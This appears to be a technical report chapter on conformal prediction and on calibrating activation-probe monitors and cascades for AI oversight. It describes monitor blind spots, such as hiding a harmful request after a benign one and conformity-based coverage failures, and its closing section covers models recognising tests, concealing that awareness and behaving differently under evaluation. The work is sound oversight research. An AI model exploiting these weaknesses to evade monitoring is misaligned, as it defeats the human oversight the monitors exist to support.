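Developers usually choose an abstention threshold by testing the tool on held-out examples. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use such examples to set a threshold with a proven error rate, however good or bad the tool is. But the proof assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which is false when the tool is used outside its validity range.

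### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, *split* conformal prediction, uses calibration examples that played no part in training the tool. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe four steps:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when answer $y$ fits input $x$ badly. For a probe, this can be one minus the probability it gives to $y$.
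2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of $n$ labelled calibration examples, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold $\hat q$ to the score at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, collect every answer that passes the threshold into a *prediction set*:
$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}.$$

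The tool then gives a verdict if the set contains exactly one answer and abstains otherwise.

With 99 calibration examples and a 5% error rate, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$. Suppose the 95th score is 0.7, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. If a probe gives a prompt a 90% probability of being harmful, only "harmful" enters the set, and the probe flags the prompt. If it gives 60%, both answers enter and the probe abstains. A better probe might have a 95th score of 0.3, so an answer would need a probability of at least 0.7. At 60%, neither answer would enter the set, and the probe would again abstain.

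The proof takes only a few lines. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score, $s_{\text{new}}$, is at most $\hat q$. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, $s_{\text{new}}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It is at most the 95th calibration score exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, so

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) = \frac{95}{100}.$$

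For other values of $n$ and $\alpha$, the probability is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Ties between scores can only raise it. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, a 5% error rate would require a position beyond the end of the list, so the set has to include every answer and the tool always abstains.

The proof doesn't depend on the probe's quality. A two-class probe that produced random numbers between 0 and 1 would also reach 95% coverage, but it would include both answers about 90% of the time. This is why *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

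### What the 95% refers to

In conformal prediction, *coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer, not the share of cases that get a verdict. This probability is over all cases, including those on which the tool abstains. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes coverage from selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers.

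The error rate among verdicts can be much higher than the error rate across all cases. Suppose a two-class probe has 95% coverage on 1,000 cases, gives a verdict on 400 and returns both answers for the other 600. A set with both answers always contains the correct one, so all 50 errors fall among the 400 verdicts, an error rate of 12.5%. If coverage is $1-\alpha$ and a share $\phi$ of cases get a verdict, the error rate among them can be as high as $\alpha/\phi$.

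Related methods can control other kinds of error, as long as loosening the threshold never makes the error less likely. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, apply one to a language model's written reasoning, where the first steps are often sound even if a later one is wrong. Their method keeps steps from the beginning until one has a risk score above a threshold $\lambda$, and leaves the rest for review. If $e(\lambda)$ of the $n$ calibration texts would have an error in the part kept, the method chooses the largest $\lambda$ for which

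$$\frac{1+e(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 texts and a 5% error rate, at most four may contain such an error. If no threshold qualifies, the method keeps nothing. On a set of school mathematics problems, it kept 81.6% of steps, compared with 77.9% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole texts, although the margins of error overlap. The method sometimes kept fewer steps when it used a score with a higher AUROC for individual steps, so AUROC was not a reliable way to choose a score.

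### Probes that predict a model's behaviour

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) uses probes to predict Llama-3.1-8B's behavior before it writes anything. A linear probe reads the activation at the prompt's last token, at layer 18 of 32, and predicts, for example, which answer the model will choose after reasoning step by step. If the probe's confidence is high enough, its prediction replaces the model's answer. Otherwise, the model writes its own answer.

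Ashok and May describe these probes as conformal, but they replace the ranked threshold with the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the accepted predictions on validation data are right. This rule directly targets the error rate among verdicts, but the proof above doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't account for chance variation in the validation data, so the true accuracy may be below 90%.

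On eight multiple-choice datasets, the probes decided an average of 37% of questions. Over 27 text-classification datasets, they reduced computation by 65% on average. The accuracy of the final answers fell by at most 1.34 percentage points on any dataset and rose slightly on average. Accuracy fell so little partly because the model's own answer was more likely to be wrong when the probe mispredicted it, so the small loss doesn't mean that the probes nearly always predicted the model's behaviour.

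The share of cases decided varied between behaviours. It was 83% for whether the model would refuse a request in a set of malicious and harmless prompts, at least 15% and 44% for whether it would decline to answer on two datasets that include unanswerable questions, and about 4% for whether it would be unsure of its answer. More than 90% of the decided predictions about refusing or declining to answer were right, but accuracy in predicting whether the model would break a required output format was as low as 84% on one dataset.

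To test the probes on unfamiliar data, Ashok and May trained them and set their thresholds on all but one of the multiple-choice or sentiment datasets, then tested them on the remaining one. The probes saved 81% of the computation on average, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The comparison with the earlier averages is rough because these cover fewer datasets, but it shows no sign that the probes abstained more often on unfamiliar data. This fits the earlier point that a linear probe's confidence need not fall when an input is new.

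### A p-value for unfamiliar cases

The same ranking can test whether a case is unlike the calibration data. This requires a warning score $d$, such as Mahalanobis distance, and its values $d_1,\ldots,d_n$ on familiar cases that played no part in fitting it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define a p-value that, for a score where high means unusual, is

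$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : d_i \ge d(x)\}|}{n+1}.$$

If two of 99 calibration cases have a distance at least as large as the new case's, $p = 3/100$. By the same argument about ranks, a familiar case gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Flagging cases with $p \leq 0.05$ therefore keeps the average false positive rate at or below 5%, even if the activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

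The guarantee doesn't cover how many foreign cases the test will catch, which depends on the score. The p-value also can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 99 cases, it is at least 0.01, however far away the activation is.

When many cases are tested at once, their p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually small distances, every new case looks more foreign. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into a single test of a whole batch, does not account for this dependence. Bates and colleagues calculate that in large samples, with three times as many test cases as calibration cases, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

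The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the average share of flagged cases that are actually familiar. It flags the cases with the $k$ smallest of the $m$ p-values, using the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. But with 1,000 test cases, 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 5\%$, it flags either at least 200 cases or none, because no p-value can be below 0.01 and $k\alpha/m$ only reaches 0.01 at $k = 200$. Flagging a single case among 1,000 would require at least 19,999 calibration cases.

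### Evidence that builds up over a stream

A long run of p-values near 0.03 is much stronger evidence than a single one. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) combine the p-values with a *test martingale*, which works like a series of bets, one on each p-value, starting with a capital of 1. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

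A bet on low p-values, for example, multiplies the capital by $1.5 - p$, which averages 1 for evenly spread values. A p-value of 0.03 multiplies it by 1.47, so twelve in a row raise it to about 102. If $S_n$ is the capital after $n$ cases, a result called Ville's inequality gives

$$P(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

If the alarm is set to go off when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the stream runs. This guarantee requires independent p-values, so the method ranks each case among all the earlier ones instead of using a fixed calibration set. It also splits its capital between betting on low p-values, betting on high p-values and not betting, because nobody knows in advance which way the scores will move.

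Vovk and colleagues tested this on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines, calibrated the method on other white wines, and then switched to red. With distance from the nearest training example as the score, an alarm set at a threshold of 100 came after a median of 29 red wines. Using prediction error instead took 55 to 156 red wines, depending on the model, and required knowing each wine's true quality. But an alarm based on prediction error is more relevant to whether the model still works, and it came fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most.

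The capital tends to shrink while nothing changes, so later changes take longer to detect. One remedy, CUSUM, raises an alarm when the capital reaches $c$ times its lowest earlier value. False alarms will then eventually occur, but the average wait for one is at least $c$ cases. Test martingales are also poor at catching isolated cases. With the bets above, one case can raise the capital by at most 50%, so a single attack in otherwise normal traffic would go unnoticed.

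### How many harmless cases certify a threshold?

The conformal guarantee of a 5% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected, so the rate for the one set they have can be higher or lower. With 99 harmless cases and a threshold at the 95th-lowest score, the true rate is between about 2% and 9% for nine out of ten calibration sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) derives a guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a guarantee of this kind for alarms based on activation probes.

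Suppose a monitor flags any case that scores above the $r$-th highest of $m$ harmless calibration scores. If the calibration cases and future harmless cases are independent and come from the same distribution, the true false positive rate $q$ follows a Beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(r,\, m-r+1).$$

This assumes there are no ties, but ties can only lower the rate. To be 95% confident that $q$ is at most $\alpha$, developers choose the largest $r$ for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is at most $\alpha$.

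The smallest usable calibration set is one where only the highest score qualifies, so $r = 1$. The true rate then exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ calibration scores falls in the top share $\alpha$ of all harmless scores. The probability of that is $(1-\alpha)^m$, and keeping it at or below 5% requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| False positive rate to certify | Harmless cases needed |
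|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The ordinary conformal threshold needs only 19 cases for an average rate of 5%, but with so few cases, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%.

At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest harmless score in the calibration set, which may be above most harmful scores. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 93 cases, developers can use the second-highest score for a 5% rate. Feng and colleagues used 2,160 safe conversations to set a 1% threshold. With that many, the certified threshold would be the 14th-highest score instead of roughly the 22nd.

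The cases must also be independent, a stricter condition than exchangeability. If an AI agent attempts the same task ten times, its scores will probably be similar, so Gao counts the attempts as one case. In one of Gao's tests, a probe for web-browsing agents had an AUROC of 0.874, but 23 independent harmless cases were too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the rule set no threshold and the monitor abstained.

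### When the assumption fails

P-values and test martingales can be used to test whether exchangeability holds, and they can detect a failure if it changes the score. Prediction sets and certified thresholds require exchangeability to hold while the tool is in use. If it doesn't, the 95% guarantee no longer applies, but the prediction sets still look normal.

Combining the two approaches only partly solves this problem. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that first discards inputs with a high OOD score and then forms prediction sets for the rest. They choose both thresholds together so that, with high confidence, the system discards at most 5% of familiar inputs and its sets contain the correct answer for at least 90% of the familiar inputs that remain. But neither guarantee covers unfamiliar inputs that pass the OOD check.

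Coverage can fail even if the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. When they then tested the models with prompts in which other models unanimously gave a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing quantization or sampling temperature after calibration also made conformal guarantees unreliable in eight small language models. Calibration therefore has to use the same kind of questions, surrounding prompt and model settings as the intended application.

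### What the remedies need to know

*Weighted conformal prediction* can restore the guarantee after a covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. It gives each calibration case a weight based on how much more common such inputs have become:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{calibration}}(x)}.$$

Suppose 100 calibration prompts are half short and half long, but only 10% of new prompts are short. Short prompts get a weight of 0.2 and long ones a weight of 1.8. If one short and four long prompts score above 0.7, they make up 5% of the calibration set but $(0.2 + 4 \times 1.8)/100 = 7.4\%$ of the total weight. A threshold of 0.7 would cover only about 92.6% of new cases, so the method raises the threshold.

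The full method also assigns some weight to the new case. If the calibration data contained nothing like it, the new case has infinite weight, so no finite threshold qualifies and the tool abstains. Abstaining is correct, but it happens only because someone has already supplied the information that the input is new.

Developers can find the ratio for prompt length by counting prompts. For activations with thousands of coordinates, they have to estimate it from a batch of new inputs, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. Uneven weights also make the threshold less stable. The 100 weighted prompts provide about as much information as 61 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula.

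Weighting doesn't help in Hu and Su's experiment because the questions are the same before and after the shift, so every weight is 1. Developers could treat the other models' messages as part of the input, but an attacker who writes those messages can change them after the developers have estimated the ratio.

Another approach is to accept weaker coverage and calculate how much weaker it could be. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the *total variation distance* between the distributions of calibration case $i$ and the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If developers choose weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in advance, then

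$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \cdots + w_n + 1}.$$

With 99 equally weighted cases, a 5% error rate and a distance of 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is only 75.2%. At a distance of 0.5, the lower bound on coverage is negative, so it provides no information.

The bound applies to any kind of shift, including a change in what the labels mean, but developers need to know the size of the shift. Measuring it would generally require labelled examples from the new source, and with enough of those, they could recalibrate instead. For gradual changes, developers can give older cases less weight without knowing exactly how large the shift is, but only if new labels keep arriving. If they reduce each case's weight by 1% every time a newer one arrives, the threshold is based on the equivalent of about 200 cases.

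Recalibration can restore coverage, but it makes the system abstain much more often. When Hu and Su calibrated a combination of their four models on questions that came with the misleading messages, average coverage returned to 90%, and the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. The system gave a verdict on only 3.6% of the questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone with the original calibration. Developers would also have to know about the misleading messages in advance.

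### How an average can hide failures

A monitor could miss every harmful prompt and still meet its coverage target. If 2% of prompts are harmful, its prediction sets can leave out the correct answer for all of them and still have 98% coverage.

One solution is to set separate thresholds for harmful and harmless calibration examples, and to include an answer in the set only if it passes its own threshold. On average, at most 5% of harmful prompts will get a set that leaves out "harmful". This guarantee still holds if harmful prompts become more or less common, as long as they remain the same kind of prompts. The guarantee requires at least 19 harmful calibration examples.

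Developers can also set separate thresholds for different languages or prompt lengths, but they need labelled examples from each group. This means they can't set one for a new kind of jailbreak until someone has recognised it and collected examples.

No useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Vovk proved that a method with 95% coverage for each input would have to include each possible answer at least 95% of the time, for almost any input that has no chance of recurring exactly. A two-class probe would then leave out each answer at most 5% of the time, so it would return both answers, and abstain, at least 90% of the time.

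Hu and Su averaged the answer probabilities of their four models and found a large failure that was not visible in the overall coverage. With the misleading messages, overall coverage was 76%, but coverage fell from 87% to 47% on the tenth of questions where the models had been only just confident enough for the correct answer to enter the set.

Abstention didn't reliably prevent wrong verdicts either. When the messages changed the combined answer from right to wrong, the prediction set contained only the wrong answer in 12% of cases, so the system gave that answer instead of abstaining. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model tested, the figure was 71%.

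## What abstention does to an oversight pipeline

When a tool abstains, another monitor or a person has to decide the case. In a typical oversight pipeline, a low-compute probe scores every conversation, and a validity check tests whether the conversation resembles the ones the probe worked on. A stronger monitor, usually a language model that reads the text, handles the doubtful cases, and a person reviews those that remain. The pipeline also needs a rule for what happens to a conversation while it awaits a decision.

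### One conversation, four steps

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot in Swahili whether it is safe to store two pesticides together. The pipeline lets a conversation through if the probe gives it less than a 10% probability of being harmful, blocks it above 90%, and sends everything in between to the stronger monitor. The probe outputs 3%, so without a validity check, the pipeline lets the question through, even though nobody has tested the probe on Swahili.

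With a validity check, the pipeline also measures the activation's Mahalanobis distance. If the distance is 130 and the threshold is 110, the pipeline ignores the 3% and sends the conversation to the stronger monitor. The check has to cover every conversation, because a check limited to mid-range probe scores would skip both the farmer's question and any attack with a low score. For example, McKenzie and colleagues found that an attacker can lower their probe's score by putting a harmful request after a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

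The stronger monitor classifies the farmer's question as harmless, but it has a validity range too. If developers have tested it on Swahili, they can accept the verdict. Otherwise the case goes to a reviewer, who needs to read Swahili and know something about pesticides. The reviewer's label can also improve the pipeline. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a probe's intended setting significantly improved the probe's performance.

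A probe takes milliseconds, a language model takes seconds and a reviewer may take hours. Each step therefore needs a default for cases that are waiting, or that nobody will ever get to:

| Reason for abstaining | What it triggers | Loss if the default is "allow" | Loss if the default is "block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's score is between the two thresholds | The stronger monitor reads the text | Attacks with middling scores get through | Ambiguous but harmless requests fail, such as a student's question about a famous data breach |
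| The activation is far from the reference data | The pipeline ignores the probe's verdict, and the stronger monitor reads the text | New kinds of attack get through | Whole groups of harmless users lose the service, such as speakers of an untested language |
| The stronger monitor is uncertain, or nobody has tested it on this source | A person reviews the case | The hardest attacks to recognise get through | Unusual but legitimate work stops |
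| The reviewer can't decide, or the queue is full | A specialist takes over, or the default becomes final | Attacks get through whenever reviewers are busy | Harmless users wait longest when traffic is heaviest |

If letting a harmful conversation through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is the better default only when more than one in eleven of the cases where the tool abstains is harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, blocking is better only if letting a harmful conversation through is more than 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is easier to justify when an agent is about to delete a database, since the deletion can usually wait, than when someone asks about a poisoning and may need an answer immediately.

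Allowing conversations that trigger a validity alarm also means that the check affects only the logs and the most unfamiliar conversations get the least scrutiny.

### What a stronger monitor adds

McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade with two of these steps, a probe and a language model. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent the $k$% nearest the median to the language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations:

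$$s_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{probe}} + s_{\text{LLM}}).$$

The other conversations kept their probe scores. When the second step was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sending it 40% of conversations gave the same average AUROC as sending it all of them. In general, the cascade matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. It didn't beat the best language model tested, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, run on every conversation. The probe combined with a weaker 1-billion-parameter model did better than either alone, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

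The median rule probably wouldn't work unchanged in real use. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, those nearest the median are ordinary and harmless, and most of the doubtful ones are near the top of the ranking. A deployed cascade should instead use a doubtful range around the decision threshold.

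The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does this with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2,\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

The researchers chose the thresholds on validation data to minimise a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone. One cascade had a lower error rate than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

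Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error rate. The individual test sets help explain this, because Flash was not better than the selected probe on all of them:

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that used known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
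| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |

A validity check that sent all very long prompts to Flash would have doubled the share of missed attacks, while one that sent all multi-turn conversations to Flash would have halved it. Developers therefore need to know which monitor does better on each kind of unfamiliar case before they decide where to send it.

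Both cascades use only the probe's score to choose which cases to send to a language model. Their results therefore show how well a language model resolves cases the probe is uncertain about, but not what happens to unfamiliar cases where the probe is confident.

A cascade also changes which false positive rate is acceptable. At a 1% rate, the best language model in McKenzie and colleagues' tests caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, and their probe caught 43%. They consider neither the probes nor most of the language models good enough to justify acting on users directly. If a flag only starts a second check, they think a rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable, and their probes catch far more at those rates. At 20%, the language model doing the second check would read only about a fifth of harmless conversations.

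### Four monitors with good AUROCs

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, tested whether activation monitors with good AUROCs could also support an alarm. It certified each threshold with 95% confidence for a false positive budget of 5% or 10%, then applied it to test cases:

| What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at the 5% budget | Caught at the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
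| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Whether an agent will follow an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors in the top two rows combine activations with information from the text, and the other two use activations alone. In the third row, the AUROC is for single attempts at a task, while the shares caught are for cases of up to ten attempts. Gao had required at least 80% recall at both budgets, which no monitor achieved.

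Adding activations to a text-only classifier still improved recall. In the high-stakes test, recall at the 5% budget rose from 37.8% to 64.2%. For refusals, it rose from 61.3% to 71.9%.

Gao distinguishes three reasons an alarm can fail, each with its own remedy. The web-browsing monitor lacked *threshold support*, meaning enough independent harmless cases to certify a threshold, so abstaining was correct. It raised no alarms on the test data, and therefore no false alarms.

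Having too few calibration cases probably reduced recall in the high-stakes test too. With only 69 harmless calibration cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score. The monitor then flagged just 0.7% of harmless test cases, well below the 5% allowed.

A monitor has poor *separability* when too many harmful cases score below any threshold that keeps false alarms within the budget. More calibration data can't fix this, so it requires a better monitor. The refusal monitor had 372 calibration cases, but it caught only 74.8% of refusals even when Gao dropped the 95% confidence requirement and aimed directly for a 5% false-alarm rate. Separability was much worse for the agent facing hidden instructions, where the monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases at the 5% budget.

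*Transport* fails when calibration cases don't represent the cases that arrive later. Another probe for hidden instructions, which read only the last token, had a threshold certified for a 10% false-alarm budget. On the test data, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. A version that also used the text reached 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The users' tasks had changed, although the model, code and threshold had not. The remedy is to calibrate on cases like those in actual use.

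The evidence on hidden instructions covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of attack. It also includes only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. But a shortage of harmful cases can't explain the excess false alarms.

Choosing between monitors by AUROC can also mean picking the one with lower recall at the false positive rate in use. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor specifically for false positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, on test data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

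### Ten chances for a false alarm

An agent may take many steps or attempts to complete a single task, and each gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If every chance has a 5% false positive rate and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} = 40.1\%.$$

If any alarm stops the agent, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64% of harmless twenty-step tasks, assuming false alarms are independent across steps.

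Steps in the same task usually resemble each other, so their false alarms tend to occur together. The false alarm rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks trigger the alarm at every step, to 50%, if no two alarms fall in the same task. Developers can't calculate the rate per task from the rate per step, however much data they collect on individual steps.

If a task has ten independent steps, keeping the rate per task at 5% requires a rate of about 0.5% per step. A simpler solution is to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless calibration task, as Gao does. This requires no assumption about how the steps within a task are related.

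The same calculation applies to a pipeline with many checks. Ten independent validity checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, would send 40% of familiar conversations to the next step.

### How many cases reach a reviewer

False alarms add up across users as well. Suppose a service has a million harmless conversations a day, of which 2% are in a language missing from the calibration data. If the monitor flags 98.4% of these, as MOOD's combined monitor did for Swahili, and 1% of the rest, the daily number of reviews is:

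| Source | Conversations | Share flagged | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated language | 20,000 | 98.4% | 19,680 |
| All other languages | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2.9% | 29,480 |

So 2% of the traffic produces two-thirds of the reviews. At three minutes each, the reviews in the uncalibrated language alone would take 984 hours a day, or the full working day of 123 people who can read that language.

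These false alarms can also reduce the number of attacks that reviewers find. Suppose the monitor flags 45 harmful conversations a day in other languages, and reviewers can read 10,000 conversations a day. Without the uncalibrated language, they could read every flagged conversation and find all 45. With it, they could read only about a third of the flagged conversations. If they chose at random, they would find about 15 of the harmful ones, so the pipeline's recall would fall by two-thirds even though the monitor's stayed the same.

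Separate queues for "probably harmful" and "unfamiliar" cases would prevent this. A combined score like MOOD's makes the two harder to separate, because a reviewer who sees only the total can't tell which signal caused the alarm.

A language model could also check the alarms before people do. If it cleared 95% of the harmless ones, 1,474 would remain. But someone would first have to test the model in the new language.

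To check the probe on the new source as a whole, reviewers could read a random sample instead of all 19,680 conversations. If the probe made no mistakes in a sample of 300, they could be 95% confident that its error rate on that source is below 1%. Developers could then add some of those conversations to the reference data, but, as with the Swahili repair, this wouldn't show whether the pipeline catches attacks in that language.

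An overall false positive rate can also hide smaller concentrations of false alarms. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, the text-only monitor's false positive rate at the 5% budget was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that involved the workplace messaging tool Slack.

### When the model recognises a test

Developers often get their calibration cases, especially the harmful ones, from tests. The resulting thresholds apply to real use only if the model works in much the same way there as it does in tests, and this is becoming less certain.

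The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

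If recognising a test changes a model's activations, a validity check fitted to test data will treat those altered activations as normal. The check may then flag many real conversations as unfamiliar, raising false alarms. If the change is too small for the check to detect, the pipeline will raise no alarm, but the probe's error rates will still have been measured on the altered activations.

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real cases. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well only when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially.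 A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. Tests may therefore mislead even when recognising the test has no effect by itself. The study measured behaviour rather than activations, so it doesn't show how far a probe's scores would shift.

To remove the cases where the model recognised a test, developers would first have to identify them, and the model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether the interaction had been a test, the model identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being in a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

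Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) recount those figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, where they also tested whether activations could reveal what the reasoning leaves out. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of this out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear, using linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely. None of these methods predicted it reliably.

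All three methods were built for the original Qwen model so that they could not learn what the sign meant. The model's extra training may have left them out of date, which could explain part of the failure. But developers who want to use such tools on an updated model face the same problem.

Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that its own models recognise tests. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The writer objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, behaviour changed. Without that information, developers can't correct their error rates for the effect of test awareness.

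Calibrating on real conversations avoids part of the problem. If reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day, they will soon have enough harmless cases to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The sample has to be random, because cases that the pipeline has already flagged or abstained on don't represent ordinary traffic.

Measuring recall this way is much harder. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a daily sample of 1,000 will contain one about every ten days, so most harmful examples will still have to come from tests and past incidents. A system optimised against a detector may also come to look ordinary to that detector, and recall measured on older examples would then be too high.
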